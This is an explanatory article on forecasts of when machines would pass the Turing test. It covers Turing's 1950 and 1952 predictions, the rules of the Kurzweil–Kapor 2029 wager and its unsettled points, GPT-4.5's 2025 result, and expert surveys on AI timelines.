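# Forecasts of When Machines Would Pass the Turing Test

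## Turing's imitation game and his forecast for the year 2000

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. A judge exchanges messages with one or more hidden participants and then decides who is human. The test is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He also predicted in the paper how well computers would do on the test in about fifty years. Other people have since predicted when a machine would pass, with dates ranging from 2000 into the next century.

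In March 2025, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges had picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. GPT-4.5 is a language model, a program that produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. In January 2026 the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport wrote that, at least as the general public understands AI, the test "has been passed". Yet questions on forecasting websites about when a machine would pass the Turing test stayed open, as did a well-known public wager, because they describe different tests from the one GPT-4.5 took. Rapaport (2026) writes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only a number of tests that resemble it.

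### The game

Turing started from a parlour game with no machine in it. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and a judge (C) sits in another. The judge knows the two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man by putting written questions to both. Turing wanted a teleprinter between the rooms so that the judge could not identify the players by their voices. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If the judge asks about hair length, for instance, he might reply that his hair is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought she would probably do best to answer truthfully, since the man can also claim to be the woman.

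Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" The standard is the men's success rate, not a fixed percentage. If men fool the judge in 35 games out of 100, a machine matches them by fooling the judge in about 35. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the man–woman game a red herring. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), disagrees and treats the game as part of the procedure for scoring the machine. Copeland's reading fits the text better, since Turing's replacement question depends on the comparison.

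Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. A few pages later he gave the part of B to a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four line-ups in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, partly because Turing, in a later radio broadcast, described the machine as pretending to be a man.

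Most people now play the version without gender, with a judge and two hidden participants, a machine and a human witness. The witness should help the judge, and the machine's programmers may use any trick. In a sample exchange that shows the kind of trick Turing had in mind, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the answer is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the error there, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

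### One hidden participant or two

In a three-party test, a judge questions a machine and a human witness, both hidden from view, and must say which is the human. The natural measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A machine picked in 30 of 100 games has a win rate of 30%. The win rate would be 50% if judges chose by tossing a coin. It would also be 50% for a perfect imitator, a hypothetical machine that judges cannot tell from a human.

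In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single hidden participant and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also mentioned this form, remarking that examiners already use the game "with the player B omitted" in oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has merely memorised it.

Percentages from two-party and three-party tests don't mean the same thing. Suppose judges in a two-party test hold 100 conversations with a machine and 100 with people, and call the machine human 45 times and the people human 60 times. The machine's 45% should be compared with the people's 60%, not with 50%, because judges can be suspicious or trusting of everyone, and even a poor program will score well with sufficiently trusting judges. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. The judge can compare it directly with a real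 person, and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

### The forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

The storage figure is in binary digits, so it comes to roughly 125 megabytes. Turing put the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using at about 165,000 binary digits, so he was assuming a machine with some 6,000 times as much storage. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. This part of the forecast turned out very well. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) notes that personal computers with about that much memory became common around the end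 of the millennium.

Turing also gave brief reasons for the rest of his forecast. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and guessed that higher thinking uses only a small fraction of it, with most of the remainder going to visual memories. He thought existing machines were already fast enough, which left the programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. Working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly enough to fill the whole store. He said that some faster method seemed desirable, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

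Turing based the date on a guess about computer memory and a rough calculation of programming labour. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described".

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This second forecast is about how people talk, so a survey might settle it but an imitation game could not. Gonçalves uses it to interpret the first forecast, reading the 70% figure as a round-number illustration of the same cultural change. On this view, the test is a thought experiment, and the people who have staged it since the 1990s misunderstood it.

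Gonçalves is right that the line-ups shift too much for Turing's paper to serve as a laboratory protocol. But Turing gave a date, a time limit, a type of judge and a percentage, and he wrote about carrying out the experiment, so it seems fair to treat his prediction as a real forecast rather than a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats whether the forecast comes true as an empirical question, and whether that would show that machines think as a separate, conceptual one.

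### How a prediction became a pass rule

A pass rule is the stated condition under which a machine counts as having passed. Turing never wrote the rule that a machine passes if at least 30% of judges take it for the human. The 30% figure follows from his forecast that by about 2000 judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which was a prediction of how well machines would do and didn't set a pass mark.

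The 70% figure is also a strange pass mark. In a three-party test, judges facing a perfect imitator would be right 50% of the time. At 70%, they can still tell the machine from the person, though not very reliably, so Turing was forecasting a machine that would do respectably but lose most of its games.

A clear early case of the other reading is a lecture by Jim Gray, a Microsoft database researcher who had won the 1998 Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, set out a dozen long-range research goals and wanted each to have a simple test, so that everyone could tell when it had been reached. The second goal was to build a system that "wins the imitation game at least 30% of the time". The choice is understandable, since Gray needed a figure and Turing's paper gives only one for how often the judge should be right.

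Gray also remarked that the judge in the man–woman game seems in practice to be right about 70% of the time. If so, a machine that fooled judges 30% of the time would do as well as the man, which was Turing's own standard. But Gray gave no data for this remark, and Turing gave no figure for the man–woman game. Under the rule he had set, Gray forecast that a machine would not pass within the next decade but probably would within fifty years, by about 2049.

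The use of 30% as a pass mark became more common. In 2014 a contest organiser announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because 33% of judges took it for a human. Scholars still disagree about how to score the test, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three approaches. Some accounts use Turing's 1950 prediction as the scoring rule. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. A third group compares the judge's accuracy with the accuracy judges reach in the man–woman game.

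Whether a machine passes can depend on which rule is used. Suppose a machine wins 40 of 100 three-party games, and men posing as women fool the same judges in 45 of 100. The machine passes the 30% rule, fails the better-than-chance rule, and falls a little short of the men. If the men had fooled the judges in only 35 games, the same machine would have passed the comparison with them.

### "At least 100 years"

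Fifteen months after the paper appeared, Turing gave a much later date in a BBC radio discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January, according to the Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the script, *AMT/B/6*. No recording survives, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing thought that if there were, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred", no machine would have a hope of succeeding for "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later.

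Proudfoot concludes that the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000 is a myth. Turing expected only the weaker performance described in his 1950 forecast by then, and he thought passing outright was much further off.

Another possible explanation is that Turing had become more careful. The BBC producer Archibald Clow, who met Turing in 1950, suspected that a poor reception for the *Mind* article was making him "excessively cautious". The phrase "no questions barred" does not clearly separate the two tests, because the 1950 judge could also ask about almost anything.

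Turing more likely gave two dates because he was describing two different tests than because he changed his mind. The 1950 forecast has a five-minute limit and allows judges to be right 70% of the time, while the radio remark has neither condition. As a rough illustration, suppose a judge who is right 70% of the time after one five-minute conversation holds nine with the same pair and takes the majority verdict. If the verdicts were independent, the judge would be right about 90% of the time. They wouldn't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the extra conversations would still help the judge. A machine could therefore meet the 1950 forecast and still lose nearly every game that lasted most of an hour. Clow's remark was a guess about Turing's mood, and there is no sign that Turing ever withdrew the earlier figure.

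### What Turing left open

Anyone who runs the test has to make several decisions that Turing didn't make, including how long it should last. His forecast mentions five minutes, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he set no duration for the game itself and didn't say it had to have one. A judge could in principle keep going until confident.

Turing also said little about the judge. In 1950 he called the judge "average", and in the broadcast he said the members of a jury "should not be expert about machines". That presumably excludes computer scientists, but it doesn't tell an organiser what to do about the many ordinary people who have now read an article on how to catch a chatbot or who talk to one every day.

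Turing specifies only the human witness's sex and willingness to help. The choice of witness affects how hard the test is for the machine, because a judge can ask about whatever the two people have in common. Jones and Bergen point out that students at one university can quiz each other about the latest slang and lunch spots on campus. The test is also easier for the machine when the witness isn't really trying. Some organisers therefore run an adversarial test, in which judges and human witnesses all try to expose the machine.

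Turing foresaw the need for many games, since he mentioned using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, but he did not say how many games to play. Small trials can mislead. A machine whose true win rate is 20% has about a one-in-three chance of winning at least 3 games out of 10, and so reaching a 30% threshold by luck. Over 100 games, its chance of winning at least 30 is about one in a hundred.

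If a pass rule relies on statistical significance, a machine can pass because the trial was too small to detect a shortfall. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Under a rule like that, 8 wins out of 20 is a pass and 160 out of 400 is a fail, although both are 40%. They dealt with this by including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and checking that their judges could reliably tell it from a person.

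Gonçalves argues that Turing wanted human-like behaviour to come from general learning, with no special preparation for the game, and that by this standard nobody has ever staged a real Turing test. Turing did write in 1950 that human fallibility should appear without special coaching. But in the broadcast he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" for seeming more human, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on preparation. The GPT-4.5 result depended on a persona prompt, written instructions telling a language model what kind of person to pretend to be, so it counts on the reading that the broadcast supports but not on Gonçalves's.

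### Turning a test into a forecasting question

A forecast can only be scored if somebody fixes these choices in advance. A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether it is settled as yes, as no or with a date. An invented example is "Will a machine pass the Turing test before 2030? This question resolves as yes if, before 1 January 2030, a machine achieves a win rate of at least 50% over 100 or more three-party games, each lasting at least 30 minutes." These criteria specify one particular version of the test, so a win rate of 73% in five-minute games would not resolve the question, though someone who read only the headline would think it should.

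The usual summary of a group's forecasts is the median, or middle answer. If five people answer 2026, 2028, 2031, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2031, while the average is 2046. The median would still be 2031 if the last person had said 2500 or never, which is why people who collect forecasts tend to prefer it.

The group's figure of 2031 doesn't account for people answering different questions. If the person who said 2026 was thinking of five minutes with an average judge, and the person who said 2100 was thinking of a long interrogation by experts, then 2031 isn't the group's estimate for either test. The two might agree completely about what machines will be able to do.

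## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager on 2029

In a bet published in April 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that none would. They had spent months negotiating what would count as passing, which few other forecasters have done. Because they agreed on the test, they disagree almost entirely about what machines will be able to do.

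The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, runs the bet as the first of its public wagers, known as Long Bets. *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms and both arguments. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

### Kurzweil's earlier dates

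Kurzweil's forecast was much vaguer in 1990. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a part of his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he expected disputed reports of a pass to begin in the decade after 2000 and the arguments over them to last for several decades. He illustrated this with an invented news story in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time. Kurzweil thought computers would pass the test beyond reasonable dispute sometime between 2020 and 2070.

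Kurzweil took Turing to have forecast an undisputed pass of the test for 2000. He expected this to take 70 to 120 years instead of 50, so he calculated that Turing would be off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. But Turing had forecast only that a machine would fool some judges for five minutes, which is an easier test.

Kurzweil settled on 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that his first book had predicted that a machine would pass in the first half of the 21st century, although the book's range extended to 2070. He kept the 2029 date in his 2005 book, according to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In July 2006, he gave AI researchers a talk on why they could be confident that AI would be able to pass the test within a quarter of a century, or by 2031. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*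 (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes on the talk.

By Kurzweil's account, other experts thought 2029 was far too early when he made the bet. Stanford University held a conference about his prediction. In 2014 he recalled the consensus there as hundreds of years, if ever, but in a 2025 podcast interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*) he recalled it as 100 years.

### Kurzweil's case

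Kurzweil divides the problem into two questions: when computers will have as much processing power as the brain, and when people will understand the brain's methods well enough to copy them.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. He expected conventional silicon chips to reach that figure before 2020. He thought Moore's law, the trend towards ever smaller transistors, would end within about fifteen years, but that computing power would keep growing. It had already grown exponentially through five successive technologies, starting with electromechanical calculators, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

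Kurzweil admitted that the software was the harder part, and he expected brain science to supply it. By his count, researchers had already reverse-engineered about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and map the brain's connections from close up, and that people would understand its principles of operation "well within thirty years", which meant before 2032.

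Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple, because the useful information in the human genome comes to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Most of the brain's complexity, he reasoned, must come from random wiring and learning, so engineers would need to build a system that can learn and then educate it. A machine with basic language skills could read all of human literature and millions of websites, far faster than a person.

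These milestones fall between about 2020 and 2032, and Kurzweil does not show how they lead to 2029. In a 2024 interview on the radio programme Science Friday, he traced the date to an estimate that matching people would take about a trillion calculations per second, which is 20,000 times lower than the figure in his 2002 essay. He may have been speaking loosely, but the precise year seems less calculated than his charts suggest.

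The route he described also turned out to be mostly wrong. Language models now do well in Turing tests, and nobody built them by scanning brains. Kurzweil more or less accepted this at the South by Southwest festival in 2024. According to Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, a transcript of the session, he said that different parts of the brain work in different ways, but that language models don't need this because what matters is the number of connections. He was much closer on how machines would learn, since language models get most of their knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text.

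### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) began with the freedom judges have to ask about any subject within human experience and to draw unusual analogies between subjects. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought it much less likely that a machine could combine ideas in new ways as well as people do.

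Kapor's main argument is that computers lack the experiences that people talk about. People have bodies, live in a physical environment, feel emotions and are conscious of themselves. A computer has nothing like this, so in his view it can't fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asks about these things.

Kapor argued that reading would not fill the gap, because people learn mainly from experience and most of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can't put it fully into words. Nobody writes such knowledge down, so a machine won't find it in books. A machine that had scanned a whole library would be an idiot savant, and a judge could easily tell it from an ordinary person.

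Kapor also thought the record of AI forecasting justified doubt. In the 1980s, enthusiasts had claimed that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, would match human specialists in many fields. Investors funded start-ups, but the programs proved unreliable outside narrow areas and the companies failed. He suspected Kurzweil was making a similar mistake by thinking of the brain as a kind of computer, as earlier scientists had thought of it as a telephone switchboard.

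### Where they disagree

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed with Kapor about expert systems but said that future AI would not use them. On consciousness, he replied that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine must be able to model itself and reflect on its actions, whether or not it feels anything. He expected machines to have real or virtual bodies. He called the point about learning from experience Kapor's most compelling argument, and answered that machines would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online.

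The point about tacit knowledge is weaker than Kurzweil allowed. The judge sees only typed words, so knowledge that never affects what a person types can't help the judge. People have already written many times about the experiences that do affect what they type, such as being cold, grieving, or burning their tongue on soup.

Kapor could reply that people also use tacit knowledge to answer questions nobody has written about. If a judge asks which is harder to carry up a spiral staircase, a wet mattress or an open umbrella, a person can imagine doing it and give an answer that isn't in any book. The main question is whether a machine that has read enough descriptions of experience can work out answers to such new questions. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is evidence that a machine can, at least well enough for a five-minute test, but Kapor's smart judge would have two hours.

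Kurzweil and Kapor both considered the test demanding. Kurzweil wrote in his argument on the bet's page that no set of tricks would let a machine without human-level intelligence pass a properly designed test. In his reply to Kapor, he argued that the machine would have to surpass people, because it would need to invent a life story and defend it under questioning, while the human witnesses could use their own.

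### The rules

Kurzweil's other forecasts show why he and Kapor needed written rules. He told TWiT that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. When the journalist John Rennie reviewed his predictions for 2009, Kurzweil defended one about displays built into eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. The Long Now Foundation remarked that judging such predictions can be "sticky".

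Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor. The rules put a committee of three in charge of the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it. These two members choose the third, and if they can't agree, the foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee appoints the three judges and the three human witnesses, writes the detailed procedures and tries above all to prevent cheating.

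The wager's rules require everyone except the computer to be a biological human as people understood the term in 2001, without genetic enhancement and without help from machine intelligence inside or outside the body. So a judge can't run the conversation through an AI detector. A strict reading might even exclude someone who relies on a chatbot at work, though that can't have been the intention. The computer may use any technology except living neurons.

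In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three witnesses by text for two hours each, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The judges must not know the witnesses, even by reputation. The witnesses and the computer try to seem as human as possible, and all four may make up a life story.

The computer has to meet two conditions to pass:

1. Each judge says whether each of the four candidates is human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
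2. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two of the three witnesses.

Here is an invented set of rankings that meets the second condition:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Witness A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Witness B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
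| Witness C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The computer ties with witnesses B and C, and a tie is enough. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the first judge wrongly accuses witness B, the second wrongly accuses witness C, and the third correctly identifies the computer. Two of the three judges have then called the computer human, so it also meets the first condition.

The second condition guards against judges who are too trusting. If all three judges called everybody human, any computer would meet the first condition, but the judges would still have to rank it, and a poor program would come last. Conversely, a computer that ranks well still fails the first condition if two judges are suspicious enough to call it a machine.

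### What the rules leave unsettled

Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials in a test session but gave no method for combining the results. Suppose a computer has an even chance of passing each of three independent trials. Its chance of passing the session is 87.5% if one pass is enough, 50% if it needs two, and 12.5% if it needs all three. Kurzweil could argue that one pass is enough because the conditions for passing refer to a single trial. Kapor could reply that there would then be no reason to require three. Each trial has only three judges, so one changed verdict can alter the result, and even a perfect imitator would sometimes fail by chance.

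It is also unclear whether the same judges and witnesses return for every trial. If they do, the judges will get better at recognising all four candidates, and the second and third trials will be harder for the computer than the first.

The rules set no requirement for how much the judges should know about AI, and the committee only has to use its "best judgment" in choosing them. The two sides might well agree to appoint people who know how chatbots fail, since Kapor's argument depends on a smart judge who is trying to expose the machine and Kurzweil's depends on a competent one. It is also unclear how adversarial the test would be, because the committee writes the judges' instructions and the witnesses only have to seem human. If the two sides disagree about these things, the committee's third member effectively decides.

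Kurzweil, the foundation or any committee member can call a session at any time and choose the computer for it. Kurzweil or a committee member who wants one before the final session in 2029 must also find the money. At $100 an hour, three trials would cost $12,600 before supervision, for 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the witnesses'. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two early sessions. It presumably has to run the final one, although no rule makes anyone responsible for calling it.

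Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Kapor therefore wins if nobody holds a test session, however good the machines are.

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules if they both agree. If either is unavailable, the committee can make changes without him. Changes are allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. An argument over almost any detail could be presented as one about fairness or Turing's aim. The rules were unchanged when Kurzweil reposted them on his website in July 2020.

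### Claims of victory and later statements

In June 2014, after the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet. Kurzweil replied that this was premature. He wrote that five-minute chats were short enough to fool naive judges, and that posing as a 13-year-old with limited English effectively restricted the conversation. He published his own chat with the program, which lost track of what he had told it, repeatedly asked where he lived, and failed to work out how many marbles were in three boxes that held two each.

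Kapor agreed. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result settled the bet, he answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which would receive the money if Kapor won, also considered the bet open. Its spokesman Dave Maass told Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, that it might be a good time for the two men to hold a competition. They don't seem to have held one.

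Kurzweil rejected a claim of the kind he had predicted in 1990, and his 2005 book had predicted that he would probably help debunk such claims. He had little to lose by doing so, since he still had fifteen years and the result plainly didn't meet the rules. But his refusal makes it harder to accuse him of accepting whatever evidence suits him.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since language models became widely used. At South by Southwest in 2024, according to Coconote, he expected two or three years of claims that a machine had passed before everybody accepted it. He noted that some people already said GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could pass. On Science Friday that year, he said most people now expected an earlier date than his. In a 2025 interview, he said a five-year period of disputed claims had already begun and would end with everyone convinced by 2029. In 1990, he had expected the controversy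 to last for decades.

Under the wager's rules, a few judges decide whether a computer has passed, regardless of what most experts or the rest of the world believe. At the festival, the interviewer asked Kurzweil when a machine would meet his own very specific definition of the test. He answered that the test was "actually not that significant" and turned to artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a computer that can do everything any person can, and which he also expected in 2029. In 2014 he had still said that the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence.

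Kurzweil has also changed his mind about what makes the test hard. In 2002 he stressed the difficulty of defending an invented life story. He later told TWiT that a machine now has to "dumb itself down", because a computer that did four days' work in 40 seconds would give itself away. Turing had made a similar point about perfect arithmetic. Kurzweil thought machines still fell short in keeping up a consistent personality, a weakness that two-hour interviews are more likely to expose than five-minute ones.

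Kapor appears to have said nothing in public about the wager since 2023, so it isn't known whether language models have changed his mind.

As of December 2026, there was no public report that anyone had called a session. This is weak evidence about whether today's machines could pass, because Kurzweil has good reason to wait. He would have to raise the money for an early attempt, the Long Now Foundation can refuse to run more than two, and the machines will probably be better in 2029. Kurzweil had an 85% chance on the forecasting website Metaculus, in a question written by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold put his chance at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves as yes only if the foundation announces that he has won.

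## What expert surveys predicted

Survey respondents usually get only a sentence or two on what counts as passing the Turing test, not detailed rules like Kurzweil and Kapor's. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, DC, when a machine would pass. Researchers who ran larger surveys have mostly left out the Turing test and asked when machines will outdo people at every kind of work.

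### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article on the survey's results, listed four milestones for a machine: talking well enough to be taken for a person (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human ability. For each milestone, participants gave their best estimate of the date and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that a machine would have reached it.

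AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports median dates for machines passing the Turing test of 2020 at 10% confidence, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%. The 2040 figure is the median of participants' best estimates, which AI Impacts treats as 50% confidence dates, though one participant seems to have meant something else by "best guess".

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel reported in their journal paper on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), that participants strongly disagreed about both the timing and the order of the milestones. A blogger who read the magazine's chart counted 15 of the 21 participants as expecting a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Some participants answered "never", most often about superhuman ability.

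The researchers told participants who asked what "Turing test" meant to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. Participants who didn't ask may have had five minutes in mind, or no time limit. The median date therefore probably mixes forecasts for different tests, and GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games doesn't count as passing the one-hour test the researchers recommended.

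The rest of the questionnaire suggests an even more demanding test. Baum and his co-authors asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four participants put the chance above 60% in all three cases, which makes sense only if they had in mind a machine with general human-level intelligence. But AI Impacts infers from the paper that Baum and his co-authors thought of the test as ordinary social conversation.

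Most of the participants probably leaned towards early dates, because people who go to a conference on AGI presumably think it can be built. AI Impacts expects some bias for that reason. Eleven of the participants were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

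Goertzel and colleagues thought their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. In 2007, the entrepreneur Bruce Klein got 888 answers to an online question about when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and most respondents expected it within fifty years. The other poll, taken at a 2006 conference called AI@50, fits much less well. A handpicked group of academic AI researchers answered a question about when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% said more than 50 years while another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter standard than passing the Turing test, so the gap may come partly from the wording and partly from who attended.

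The AGI-09 participants also doubted that money would help much. They moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion a year in funding (or $1 billion, because of a typo in some copies of the survey). Many thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and several thought that much money would slow things down. The language models that later did well in Turing tests came from companies that spent billions of dollars on computing. Like Kurzweil, the participants may have given reasonable dates with a poor idea of how machines would pass the test.

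### Whether imitation is harder than science

The researchers had expected machines to pass the Turing test well before doing Nobel-quality work, because people can hold a conversation decades before they can do original science. The answers somewhat surprised them. Nearly all respondents agreed that superhuman ability would come last or at the same time as the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the other three.

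One participant thought the Turing test harder than Nobel-level science because the machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another argued that passing the test would take the same kinds of intelligence as winning a Nobel, plus the ability to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third pointed out that human minds get bored, wander and care about sexual attraction, all of which would hinder research. Goertzel and colleagues added that nobody had a good reason to pay for a machine that could disguise its abilities.

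These arguments apply to a machine that is already much cleverer than people. But most human witnesses couldn't do Nobel-quality science either, and a judge who expects an ordinary person won't ask for any. A machine could therefore pass without first becoming so clever that it had to hide its ability. The argument about cost also turned out to be weak, because companies had good commercial reasons to build machines that talk naturally, and writing a persona prompt costs almost nothing.

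The participants were right that concealment matters, since GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to do as well as it did. Whether they were right about the order depends on what counts as Nobel-quality science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so one could say that a machine met this milestone before GPT-4.5 passed in March 2025. But AlphaFold does one narrow job, which people chose. If the machine has to choose its own problems, AlphaFold doesn't count and the five-minute Turing test came first.

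One participant predicted that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Many people now say something similar about language models and the Turing test.

### What the larger surveys asked instead

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom thought such a machine would very likely be able to pass a Turing test. If they were right, the survey gives only a latest date for passing the test, and a machine might pass much earlier.

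Later researchers used the same phrase, or a very similar one, for a harder standard. In a 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues set the standard as machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors have run the largest series of surveys, starting in 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They received answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

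They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778 from six conferences and journals. The 2023 definition excluded aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury. Being mistaken for a human might well be one of these aspects, and it isn't something employers pay people to do. So the definition doesn't strictly require a machine that could pass a Turing test, although many respondents probably assumed one.

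In 2023, the researchers asked about something close to the Turing test. About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to "talk like a human expert on most topics". The question left out the test's judge and human witness, and a machine that talked like an expert on most topics would be easy to identify because people don't have such broad expertise.

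Grace's surveys also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the dates from all three surveys:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
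| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them showing how the probability rises over time. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%, whereas the AGI-09 dates are median forecasts. Someone who answers "never" has a curve that stays near zero, which lowers the average and makes the date later.

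In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she had run the survey a fourth time in 2024 and that the results were coming soon.

### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

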